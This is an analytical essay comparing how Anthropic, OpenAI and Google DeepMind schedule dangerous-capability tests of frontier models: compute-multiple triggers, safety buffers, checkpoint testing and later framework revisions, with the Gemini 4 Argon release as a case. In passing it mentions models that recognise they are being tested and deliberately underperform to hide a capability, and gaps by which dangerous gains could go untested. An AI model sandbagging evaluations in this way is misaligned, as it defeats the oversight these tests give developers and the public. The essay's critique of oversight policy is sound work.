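Anthropic explained in the changelog that it changed the schedule because the three-month rule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over improving their methods. The company still wanted a buffer, but said the science of testing was "not currently mature enough" to support a precise figure. Instead of setting a figure, it required staff to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in post-training. If they couldn't make that case, Anthropic would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

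This usefully shifted the burden of proof. Under the first policy, a model could stay under its existing protections until it passed a test for dangerous capabilities. Now Anthropic had to show that those protections were enough, and a badly designed test would weaken its case.

If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than a fourfold rise in effective compute until the stronger safeguards were ready. If a model required ASL-3 security that Anthropic didn't yet have, the company would pause any pretraining run that reached the same effective compute as that model. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept the same triggers and mainly changed the list of thresholds and the kinds of insider that the security measures had to stop.

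### Fewer and deeper tests

Anthropic based its case for a longer interval on its own experience, and the review supports it. Testing had run three days late, while weak testing had affected both the scores and the buffer. Testing more often wouldn't have improved the scores or the buffer. If testers don't let a model reason in writing, they can miss the same ability in January and again in April. They would underestimate it most in models trained to reason, which were just then arriving.

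But a longer interval also uses up more of the margin. The calculation below uses Anthropic's growth estimate to find how much more, and assumes that the compute trigger measures only pretraining, which grows about 12-fold a year (4.2 × 2.8). At that rate, fourfold growth takes nearly seven months, so the time trigger comes first under either policy. A full assessment takes one month, during which all three sources of growth continue.

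| Time trigger | Growth when testing starts | Growth when results arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2.4-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Six months | 5.9-fold | 7.9-fold |

With the old sixfold buffer, a three-month schedule would have left plenty of room. On a six-month schedule, compute growth would have nearly used up the buffer when testing began and well exceeded it by the time the results came in. Anthropic dropped the buffer in the same revision, which removed the number readers could have used to see this.

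The 35-fold figure may be too high. Stein-Perlman suspected that a threefold yearly gain from post-training was too generous. If post-training added nothing, growth over six months would be only 3.4-fold. But the estimate was Anthropic's own and appears in the same document as the six-month rule.

Post-training could also produce much larger jumps. OpenAI had introduced o1 about a month before the revision, and its ninefold gain over GPT-4o on hard science questions exceeded the entire old buffer. Anthropic had relaxed the rule meant to catch such gains just as they were getting bigger.

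Frequent preliminary assessments could have made up for this. If staff ran the automated tests on every finished model with its reasoning switched on, they would notice a jump like o1's immediately and order a full assessment, whatever the date. The policy's main text allows for that, since it refers to performance on automated tests. But the footnote suggests a narrower reading, because it defines effective compute by comparison with a pretrained model and describes tracking it during pretraining. Under that reading, a model could improve enormously in post-training and still go up to six months without a full assessment.

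A full assessment could come even later, because Anthropic never defined "routinely". Stein-Perlman gave the example of a company that runs the preliminary assessment every two months. If one falls five and a half months after the last full assessment, it doesn't trigger another because six months haven't passed. The full assessment then doesn't begin until the next preliminary one, at seven and a half months. The stress-testing team member read the policy as already promising a full assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was surely the intention, but he wanted Anthropic to write it down so that outsiders could say exactly what it had committed to.

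A critic from SaferAI, which assesses companies' risk management, made a broader version of this complaint in a statement quoted in the same discussion. He argued that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with a request for trust, and that it could now change its standards to suit itself as its models improved. He had expected the policy to get more specific. Stein-Perlman agreed that the new version was vaguer, but thought the critic overstated how precise the old one had been.

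The criticism of the buffer is only half fair, because Anthropic couldn't verify the sixfold figure, and an unverifiable number gives false comfort. But it had no such excuse for leaving open how often it would run the preliminary assessments. These need few resources and are largely automated, so a promise to run them every month, or on every new model, would have taken up little of the time that the longer interval was meant to free up for testers.

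Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for the moment, but wouldn't be once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. At that point, he would want the final version of each model tested before its release. He recognized that this would again give the company a reason to rush, because the launch would be waiting on the results.

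## OpenAI's twofold compute trigger and what replaced it

In December 2023, three months after Anthropic adopted its fourfold trigger, OpenAI promised to test its models whenever effective compute had more than doubled. A fourfold rise is two doublings, so OpenAI's rule called for testing twice as often. In April 2025, OpenAI issued a new version of its framework that has no compute multiple and ties most testing to deployment.

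### The 2023 framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four areas of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research. OpenAI would rate a model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if the risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if the risk was high or lower.

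OpenAI planned to run its tests before, during and after training, "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". It gave a more than twofold rise in effective compute and a major algorithmic breakthrough as two events that would call for a test. The compute trigger was therefore formally one example of a broader rule based on capability changes. That rule would have covered a jump like o1's, which took little extra training compute. But OpenAI never specified what made a change trivial, so outsiders could check only the compute threshold. Even that was incomplete, because OpenAI didn't explain how it would measure effective compute or which earlier model it would use as the baseline.

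OpenAI intended to test three versions of a model. The first was the pretrained base model, with prompts tailored to the task. The second was fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse and had no safeguards, to approximate the worst known case. Results from the first two determined how strong the company's security had to be. The third version had safeguards, and its results determined whether OpenAI could release it. According to a later critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company ignored its promise to fine-tune. If so, its tests may have underestimated what a determined attacker could get from a model, and running the same tests at every doubling of compute wouldn't have fixed that.

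### Forecasts in place of a buffer

Anthropic had paired its fourfold trigger with a sixfold safety buffer, while OpenAI relied on forecasts instead of a numerical buffer. OpenAI had to strengthen its security if a model reached high risk in any area or if staff forecast that it would. If they forecast critical risk, OpenAI had to have enough safeguards ready before the model reached that level. The testing team also had to report monthly to OpenAI's leadership, its board and an internal Safety Advisory Group, although the leadership, the board or the group's chair could change the interval.

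OpenAI illustrated this with a hypothetical case. The team discovers a much better way to prompt its models, updates its estimates, and finds that a model now in training will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops developing that model until it has suitable safeguards. A good forecast would serve the same purpose as a buffer, because staff would know about the danger before the model reached it. But OpenAI didn't specify how far ahead it had to forecast or how accurate the forecasts had to be, and forecasts are least reliable when the next model is much larger than any that staff have data on.

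A twofold trigger doesn't need much of a buffer while growth is steady. At 9-fold growth a year, effective compute rises 1.2-fold during a month of testing, so it is at 2.4 times the last tested level when the results arrive. One large run is harder to keep up with, because the model passes the first few doublings quickly. Suppose a run takes 100 days at a constant rate and uses 15 times as much compute as the previous model, which is about the step from Grok-2 to Grok-3. If methods don't change, the new model reaches twice the previous model's effective compute on day 13, four times on day 27 and eight times on day 53. If a full assessment starts on day 13 and takes 30 days, the results arrive on day 43, when the model is at 6.5 times the earlier level and the next test is more than two weeks overdue.

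OpenAI would have had to pause such a run or make do with quicker tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, praised the twofold trigger but noted that drawing out a model's full abilities at every doubling is neither fast nor cheap. He also doubted that any small team could find everything the public would find after release, and wanted OpenAI to set its risk thresholds low enough to allow for what the team missed.

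### The argument that two is safer than four

In feedback it prepared for OpenAI, SaferAI called the twofold trigger a substantial improvement on Anthropic's fourfold one. It cited evidence that in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up patterns from earlier in a text and use them later, had emerged fully over a fivefold rise in compute and had substantially changed the risks. SaferAI argued that another ability could therefore conceivably change the risks over a threefold rise or less, and that a developer that tested only at every fourfold rise might miss it.

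*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, examined 34 language models at saved points during training. It measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th (a token is a word or part of a word). This gap should be larger in models that make better use of earlier text. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 on the paper's scale for prediction error as training went from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, then stayed about the same for the rest of training.

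For a model of fixed size, compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so this was a doubling of compute, not a fivefold rise. Olsson and colleagues saved the small models 200 times during training, and in those models the change happened between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, a threefold rise. The timing is less certain in the larger models because they saved only about 15 copies of each. Each copy had roughly twice as much training as the one before, so they couldn't locate the change more precisely than to within a doubling.

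A faster change makes SaferAI's worry more serious, but it also weakens the case that a twofold trigger would solve the problem. If an ability emerges over a W-fold rise in compute and the developer tests at every M-fold rise, the average number of tests that fall during the change is ln W / ln M:

| Ability emerges over | Tests during the change, twofold trigger | Tests during the change, fourfold trigger |
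|---|---|---|
| 5-fold rise | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 3-fold rise | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 2-fold rise | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If the change spans a fivefold increase in compute, which is SaferAI's figure, even a fourfold trigger always puts at least one test inside it. If the change spans only a doubling, a fourfold trigger misses it half the time. A twofold trigger would put one test inside it, but possibly right at the start, when there is almost nothing to detect. The more dependable benefit of a twofold trigger is that compute can at most double after the change before the next test, rather than quadruple.

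In-context learning is also a poor example to base a trigger on, because it appeared so early. In the large models, it emerged about 1–2% of the way through training. In the 15-fold run described above, 2% of training is 0.3 times the previous model's compute, so neither trigger would have prompted a test by then. The ability also emerged after about the same number of tokens in models ranging from 13 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest model needs roughly a thousand times as much compute per token as the smallest, so the ability appeared at very different levels of compute.

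Olsson and colleagues measured prediction error, so their results don't show whether dangerous abilities emerge as abruptly. They did see a reason for concern, since undesired behaviour could also appear suddenly. In-context learning was easy to spot because it caused a visible bump in the model's overall prediction error, which developers track anyway, but the researchers noted that the emergence of an ability like arithmetic would barely show up there. Their results support testing more often than every fourfold rise in compute if a developer has the resources, but they don't establish that testing at every twofold rise is safe.

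SaferAI thought OpenAI's choice was wiser only "if they're able to stick to it". It also wanted a rule for improvements made after a model's release, because it expected that within a year people would have better fine-tuning, prompting and tools than anything the testers had tried. It suggested that OpenAI adopt Anthropic's three-month rule.

### Testing tied to deployment

OpenAI did neither. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no compute trigger and no fixed interval for retesting models. The attached list of twelve key changes includes matters as small as giving safety drills a lower priority, but it omits the end of the twofold trigger. Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the list was incomplete and that readers shouldn't rely on it.

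The second version applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights
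- a small update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises this wide scope, though it criticizes much else. Covering internal agents partly addresses the problem that a model can be dangerous before release. The rule on customer fine-tuning and published weights is also useful, because both can make a model more dangerous without further training by OpenAI, and no compute trigger would catch that.

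The rule for small updates is weaker. It applies only after OpenAI notices an unexpectedly large gain, so OpenAI must already have measured the update somehow. Gains can also add up without any single one being surprising. If ten updates in a row each raise effective compute by 15%, it rises fourfold in total. Counting from the last full test, the old trigger would have required new ones after the fifth and tenth updates. Under the new rule, OpenAI could treat each update as routine unless someone judged that the latest one might plausibly reach a threshold.

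For a model still in training, OpenAI will choose a checkpoint to test only if its forecasts and threat models (its accounts of how a capability could lead to harm) suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If a model reaches the "critical" threshold, the most dangerous level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate, so it needs to notice the danger during training. But if the forecast is too low, OpenAI has no obligation to run the test that would reveal the mistake.

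A model reaches OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it speeds up research so much that a generation of progress takes about four weeks, for several months running. Mowshowitz calculated that at least three generations would pass before anyone could confirm the speed-up. Someone had told him that this measure was only a backstop, but that delay would still make it useless as a warning.

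### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

The second version of OpenAI's framework has two tiers of tests. Before deployment, OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations" on every model the framework covers. These are automated tests of abilities that stand in for the dangerous ones. In biology, for instance, OpenAI tests how well a model can troubleshoot the laboratory processes involved in making a weapon. Staff set an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance. A score at that level suggests that the model may have reached the capability threshold itself.

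The results go to the Safety Advisory Group. If no score has reached its alarm level, the group can conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can call for a "deep dive", which may include attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, assessments by outside organizations, or laboratory studies. OpenAI says deep dives also periodically check whether the automated tests measure the right things, but it doesn't say how often.

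Fixed alarm levels have an advantage over a compute trigger because they don't need a baseline model. If OpenAI runs the automated tests on all ten of the small updates above, it compares each result with the same fixed level, so it won't miss a gradual rise just because each step is small. This depends on testing every update, but OpenAI requires the tests only for models that fall under the framework.

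A very large step in compute is harder to handle this way, because a single run could take a model from well below the alarm level to well above the real threshold. If OpenAI tests only before deployment, the alarm comes after training is over. Setting the alarm level lower would help only if OpenAI also tested checkpoints during training, or if it treated a score just under that level as a reason not to start a much larger run. OpenAI hasn't published how far the alarm levels are from the real thresholds.

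*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticizes OpenAI for not mentioning a safety buffer, a conservative allowance for what better testing might reveal. OpenAI concedes that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, but the tests are meant to find an upper bound, and adding a buffer is one way to get closer to it. The critique also says that OpenAI has rushed tests to finish them before a release. It argues that a buffer would be better than requiring every test to be complete by launch day, because delaying a launch is expensive and usually unnecessary. Mowshowitz also complained that OpenAI had recently released models after very short testing periods.

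### OpenAI's reason for the change

OpenAI explained why it needed automated tests, but not why it dropped the twofold trigger. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". Expert studies are too slow to keep up with frequent releases, so OpenAI had built a growing set of automated tests that could.

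This fits the evidence on reasoning models, whose gains mostly don't show up in raw training compute. But OpenAI's old rule used effective compute, which is meant to reflect such gains, and it separately required tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Frequent releases are a good reason to add automated tests, but they do much less to justify removing a trigger that applied during training. OpenAI was also still training large models, such as GPT-4.5, which it had recently released.

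*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares what OpenAI's wording permits with what it appears to promise, and concludes that the company requests evaluation for a small minority of AI risks and requires it for none. That seems slightly too harsh on the tests themselves, since OpenAI states plainly that every model covered by the framework undergoes the automated tests. The company has more discretion over which models are covered. Its Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, and its leadership can make decisions without the group. Effective compute is hard to measure, but requiring tests whenever it grows by a fixed multiple would leave the company less room to decide that a test isn't needed.

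Some other objections had little to do with when OpenAI tests its models. Fortune (2025), for example, reported criticism of a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause affects how strongly OpenAI must safeguard a dangerous model.

### The 2026 governance framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, so the new document adds to the 2025 rules without replacing them. It keeps the automated tests before deployment and adds some dates, but it doesn't bring back a compute multiple for testing.

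OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the safety report on each of its most capable models that fall under the EU's AI Act. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. It will update a report sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed what the model can do. It will review the framework itself at least once a year.

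The six-month date is a deadline for a decision, and OpenAI can meet it without running a full assessment. Staff need recent measurements to judge whether capabilities have changed. These would most likely come from what OpenAI calls "light touch" evaluations, which it may run when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. Such evaluations would suit a long series of small updates, but OpenAI has made them optional. A commitment to run them on every update would close most of the gap in the 2025 rules, with little extra work if the tests are already automated.

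OpenAI also describes a non-numerical margin of safety. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. This resembles the burden of proof that Anthropic adopted in 2024. OpenAI's approach makes it less likely to miss a danger once it has test results, but doesn't affect when it runs the tests.

The new dates have little effect on models still in training, because OpenAI applies the governance framework to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Risk assessments "may" also take place during development, but the document doesn't specify when. During a long run, the main safeguard is still the 2025 rule that OpenAI tests a checkpoint if its own forecasts justify doing so. OpenAI put a very large run on hold in August 2026 and has since planned to rewrite the Preparedness Framework.

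## Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger and its early-warning tests

The framework Google DeepMind published in May 2024 triggered testing at every sixfold rise in effective compute. This was looser than Anthropic's fourfold rule and OpenAI's twofold one, and Google DeepMind was the first of the three companies to drop its fixed multiple. Since then it has relied on signs that a model has become more capable, and by April 2026 it had a fairly detailed procedure for doing so.

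### The 2024 framework

Version 1.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. For each area, Google DeepMind described one or two "critical capability levels", its name for capability thresholds. For example, a model would reach a cybersecurity level if it could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with weak security.

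Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It called the tests "early warning evaluations", and a pass meant that the model might reach a critical level before the next round. The buffer between a pass and a critical level was the same size as the trigger (sixfold, or three months), which left no allowance for growth during the tests.

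In a footnote, the company roughly estimated that a sixfold rise in effective compute means a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. It didn't show its calculation, but a common rule of thumb gives about the same answer. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. If a developer increases both by the same factor, compute rises with the square of that factor, so six times the compute gives a model √6, or about 2.4, times larger. If better methods account for a factor of 1.5 of the sixfold rise, training compute only has to quadruple, which doubles the model's size. With unchanged methods, a thirtyfold increase in compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger. Size is therefore a rather insensitive measure of effective compute, and a model that has only doubled in size may have used up the whole buffer.

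Google DeepMind based its measure of effective compute on scaling laws, which are of little use for measuring gains from post-training, so it needed a separate limit for fine-tuning. But a model can gain from both effective compute and fine-tuning at once. Anthropic informally guessed that post-training adds a factor of 3 a year, or about 1.32 in three months. At that rate, a model just short of both limits could have improved almost 7.9-fold (6 × 1.32) since its last test without triggering a new one.

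The amount of improvement that "three months of fine-tuning progress" represents can also vary. If developers scale reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, as in the estimate that Epoch AI cited, they increase it 5.6-fold in three. Three months of progress at that rate could be far greater than three months of progress a year earlier, and the buffer would have to be larger.

### How the multiple disappeared

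Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, no longer included either number. Google DeepMind now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", and also to test any of them that might show an "exceptional increase in capabilities over previous models". Where appropriate, it would assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training. It renamed the pass mark an "alert threshold" and no longer defined the buffer by a multiple or a number of months.

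Google DeepMind gave no reason for dropping the multiple. It explained other changes in footnotes, such as the removal of autonomy as a separate area of risk, which its new section on models that undermine human control mostly covered. It also listed plans for better risk modelling and better ways of drawing out a model's abilities, but didn't mention the multiple there either.

Google DeepMind may have dropped the sixfold multiple because it had become harder to defend. OpenAI had introduced o1 the previous September, and the reasoning models that followed improved a great deal with little extra training compute. This is a guess, and it explains dropping the compute trigger better than dropping the three-month one, which was meant to catch gains from post-training. The timing is also odd, because Google DeepMind had aimed to implement version 1.0 by early 2025 and so withdrew the sixfold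 rule at about the time it was due to take effect.

Version 3.0 followed on 22 September 2025. It replaced "regularly" with specific events. Google DeepMind would assess a new frontier model's risks for its first external deployment, and again if a later version had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. This obligation lasted until the company retired the model or deployed a more capable one. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the update described its risk assessment process in more detail, which is true, but by then the framework no longer included a compute multiple.

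| Version | When a full assessment is due | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Sixfold, or three months |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "Regularly", and after an exceptional rise in capability | No number; adjustable |
| 3.0, September 2025 | For the first external deployment, and after a material gain | No number; adjustable |
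| 3.1, April 2026 | Before the first external deployment, and after a material gain that could undermine the case for accepting the model's risks | No number; adjustable |

Google DeepMind also loosened its plan for responding to an alarm. Under version 1.0, if a model passed the tests before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold or take extra steps, such as writing more precise tests. Under version 2.0, its response "may" include a hold. The later versions instead list conditions under which Google DeepMind will accept a model's risks and continue.

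### Version 3.1 as a procedure

Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, added a lower set of thresholds called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, names these and tighter security against misuse as the two main changes. The update also set out the testing procedure more fully. A full assessment, which Google DeepMind calls a "critical capability assessment", becomes due in the following way:

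1. Staff establish whether they have a new model or a new version of an old one. Two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A new frontier model needs a full assessment before its first external deployment.
2. For a new version, staff wait until a post-training run finishes and then compare various checkpoints with the last one that had a full assessment. They look at the version's provenance (what it was built from), its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks.
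3. If they find a material gain, they consider whether it could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. They may run lightweight early-warning tests, including automated ones, to confirm that the version is still below the thresholds.
4. If the gain is material and could undermine those reasons, the version needs a full assessment before external deployment.

This catches much that a compute trigger misses. Staff would notice a jump like o1's from the benchmark scores in step 2, and they would flag a model distilled from a much stronger one because of its provenance, regardless of how much compute its own training used. Because the comparison goes back to the last full assessment, small updates can't add up unnoticed.

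In theory, the procedure also suits a sequence of one big run and many small updates. The big run produces a new model, which automatically triggers a full assessment. Each update gets a less demanding check, so staff don't have to repeat months of expert work for a version that has hardly changed.

But version 3.1 made the second assessment easier to avoid than it had been under version 3.0, seven months earlier. Under version 3.0, a material increase in performance was enough to require one, because the company said such an increase might mean its earlier justification no longer held. Version 3.1 turned that reason into an extra condition, so staff can now find a material gain, conclude that it doesn't affect the justification, and skip the assessment. This is sensible if the model has only become better at writing poetry, but more worrying if it has become much better at programming, because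 staff must then judge without a full assessment how much closer it is to a threshold for cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind describes an increase as material if it could undermine the justification, for instance because the new version has crossed a critical level and the old one hadn't. This example doesn't help much in deciding when to order a full assessment, because the purpose of the assessment is to find out whether a model has reached a critical level. If staff required evidence that strong before ordering one, they would learn of the danger only after the model had crossed that level, and the buffer would have served no purpose.

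The timing rules have gaps during training and internal use. Version 3.0 listed the end of a pretraining run as one occasion for checking capabilities, while version 3.1 ties these checks to post-training runs. The company says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", but it doesn't commit to testing at any set point during pretraining. Once a model has reached a relevant threshold, the company promises a review before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. But it must first know that the model has reached the threshold, and the only full assessment with a fixed deadline comes before external deployment.

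### Moving the alarm

Since version 2.0, Google DeepMind has reserved the right to run early-warning tests more often, or to move its alert thresholds, when the "rate of progress" makes its buffer look too small. Either change can compensate for models improving faster than expected, by shortening the gap between tests or by triggering alerts earlier.

Suppose an alert threshold is set at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. The current model is just below the threshold, and the next training run will raise effective compute 15-fold. The new model would end up at about 15/6, or 2.5 times, the dangerous level, with no alert before training starts. Testers could add a round of tests partway through the run, when effective compute has grown about 3.9-fold. The model would then be at roughly 65% of the dangerous level and would trigger the alert in time.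 Or they could lower the threshold to one-fifteenth of the dangerous level. The current model would already be above it, so the company would be warned before starting the run.

A fixed sixfold rule can't adapt like this, so the clause is an improvement on version 1.0. But it relies on the rate of progress, which the company can observe only in models it already has. That rate may look normal before an unusually large run. A better guide is the compute budgeted for the run, which the developer knows months ahead. The clause allows Google DeepMind to use that figure but doesn't require it to, and the word "may" leaves the company free to change nothing.

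Version 3.1 also lets Google DeepMind update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still distant from the critical level. Some rule like this is necessary, because a test that always triggers an alert is useless. Anthropic's first policy, though, required the company to write new tests and update the policy itself before it could resume training. Google DeepMind doesn't list its alert thresholds in the framework, so it can raise one without publishing a new version. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was correcting an oversensitive test or avoiding an inconvenient alert.

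### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's releases in 2026 were uneven in roughly the way that makes testing hard to schedule. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February. Google then promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but it still hadn't appeared by late September (Dias, 2026, *Nothing is on Fire at Google*). In the meantime, the company released four models from its smaller Flash line in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). It then released Gemini 4 Argon. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called Gemini 4 "our most ambitious pre-training run yet".

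The size of the jump depends on the baseline. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave Argon 53 points on its index of general benchmarks (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). That was 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous model above the Flash class, but only 12 above Gemini 3.8 Flash. A rule that covered only the largest models would therefore have missed the 11 points gained by Flash, nearly half of the total.

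Google DeepMind's definition of a frontier model handles this well because it depends on whether a model's general abilities come near or exceed those of other Google models, regardless of size. Gemini 3.8 Flash looks like a frontier model by that standard. Each Flash release would then need a full assessment only if it came from a new foundational training run. Four releases in 106 days is about one every five weeks. If a full assessment takes a month, as Anthropic hoped its own would, testing every release in full would keep staff busy almost continuously. Classifying some releases as new versions would save a lot of work, and the company makes that decision too.

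Argon's case is simpler. It came from a new pretraining run, which makes it a new model, so a full assessment was due regardless of its scores. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and includes tests by outside organizations. For weapons, it also considers whether the model recognized that it was being tested and deliberately did badly. This matters however often models are tested, because a test run on time can still miss a dangerous capability if the model hides it.

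The deadline for the assessment is less simple because Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, and Artificial Analysis reported that day that Google was rolling it out to selected users. Cybersecurity defenders came first, according to Riley (2026) in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. General release followed on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, and Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

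Under the ordinary rule, Google had to finish the full assessment before the first outsiders got access, around 30 September. But version 3.1 lets the company skip the full assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as a release to a small number of trusted testers, if its governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a threshold. If Google applied this exception to the cybersecurity defenders, the deadline moved to 13 October. The safety report is dated October 2026, which is consistent with either deadline and doesn't show when the tests took place.

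Two weeks' difference is minor compared with the time a large model may spend inside the company before its release. Google's three-month rule from 2024 would have called for at least two rounds of testing between February and the end of September, while version 3.1 required none based on elapsed time alone. Gemini 3.5 Pro is a more awkward case because no deadline for a full assessment applies until Google releases it, even though its weights could be stolen or staff could be using it. Google may well have tested the model anyway.

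Argon also shows why a past rate of progress is a poor guide to the next step. Google took at least four months to gain the 11 points from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Dias dates to July or later. It gained the next 12 in at most three months. A tester who extrapolated from the earlier rate would have expected a smaller step. Pichai's remark about the pretraining run, made when Google reported its second-quarter results, was a better warning.

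The cause of such a gain matters too, because one of Google DeepMind's critical levels is that AI "has been used to accelerate AI development", so that progress speeds up substantially from historical rates. To judge whether AI has reached this level, the company may use evidence about its own progress, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into using AI for AI research. An unusually fast gain would point towards the threshold if AI produced it, but not if extra chips did.

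Google's safety report found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, though AI was automating some parts of it. A month before Argon's announcement, Shao had reported that the company believed it was getting close to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build its successors. Both can be true, since a company can be close to recursive self-improvement before it has a measurable effect. To work out what caused Argon's gain, outsiders would need Google's compute figures and a way to separate the effect of compute from that of better research.

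### Who decides what is material

The procedure would be much easier to trust if Google DeepMind said how large a gain counts as material. General benchmarks can measure a gain, as the Argon scores show, but the company has published no cutoff. One employee might consider a 12-point gain material while another considers it ordinary progress, and both could defend their view from the text. With a fourfold compute trigger, people can still argue about how to measure compute, but they know which result would require a test.

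A good reason not to fix a single number is that a ten-point gain on a general index could come mostly from fewer invented facts or mostly from better programming, and the second is more worrying for cybersecurity. A separate cutoff for each area of risk would help most, set low enough that crossing it only prompts a closer look. Google DeepMind already has the lightweight early-warning tests for this. It could run them after every post-training run, but version 3.1 says only that it "may" do so.

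Regular quick tests would also make single mistakes less serious. Suppose a check has a 10% chance of missing a material gain. If the gain persists and the baseline stays the same, staff have another chance to notice it at the next update. If errors were independent, the chance of missing it twice would be 1%, and at the Flash models' pace the second check would come about five weeks after the first. In practice the errors won't be independent, because a benchmark that can't detect a new ability in August probably won't detect it in September. A full assessment at least once every six months, even for a model that seems unchanged, would limit how long such an ability could go unnoticed. Google DeepMind dropped its time trigger in 2025 and has not replaced it.

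## Testing checkpoints during a training run: Claude Opus 4

Google DeepMind compares checkpoints after a post-training run finishes. That may be late for a model many times larger than the last one, and measuring earlier requires testing the model during training. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 at several points before releasing it in May 2025. Some scores varied considerably between checkpoints.

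### Steps in a checkpoint test

Testing an unfinished model takes four steps:

1. Engineers save a copy of the weights. Training continues on the original, so the run doesn't have to stop.
2. They give the copy some post-training, because a model fresh from pretraining only continues text and may answer a question with more questions. Anthropic's policy at the time set a minimum of basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.
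3. They try to get the model's best performance. They give it search tools and software, let it reason at length, read its failed attempts and rewrite the prompts.
4. They score it against levels set beforehand. On Anthropic's long virology tasks, for example, a score below 50% meant that a model was safely under the threshold, a score above 80% suggested that it had reached it, and anything in between called for more testing.

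On one set of AI research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.440, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). Anthropic was still looking for the cause, but suspected that it had tuned the prompts to the older model. Both scores were well under the alarm level of 0.6, so the mistake, if there was one, did no harm. Prompts will often suit a new checkpoint poorly, because nobody has had time to learn how to prompt it.

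Even a well-prompted checkpoint is usually less capable than the finished model. One reason is the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of data changes the weights. Developers typically keep it fairly high for most of a run and lower it towards the end, which improves the model. *EvoLM* (2025) measured the effect by training small models to completion on 20 or 40 billion tokens, then comparing them with checkpoints taken after the same number of tokens in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse on both general tasks and mathematical reasoning.

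This also makes estimates of effective compute too low if a developer bases them on a checkpoint's own prediction error, so a test due at a fourfold increase will happen late. Testers can correct for this by briefly training a copy of the checkpoint with a falling learning rate before they test it.

Missing post-training can matter more. On hard science questions, o1's reasoning training improved performance about as much as increasing GPT-4o's pretraining compute ninefold would have. Basic fine-tuning for instructions and tools wouldn't produce a gain that large, so tests of a checkpoint with only that fine-tuning could underestimate the finished model's capabilities by more than a sixfold buffer would cover.

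### The cost of testing

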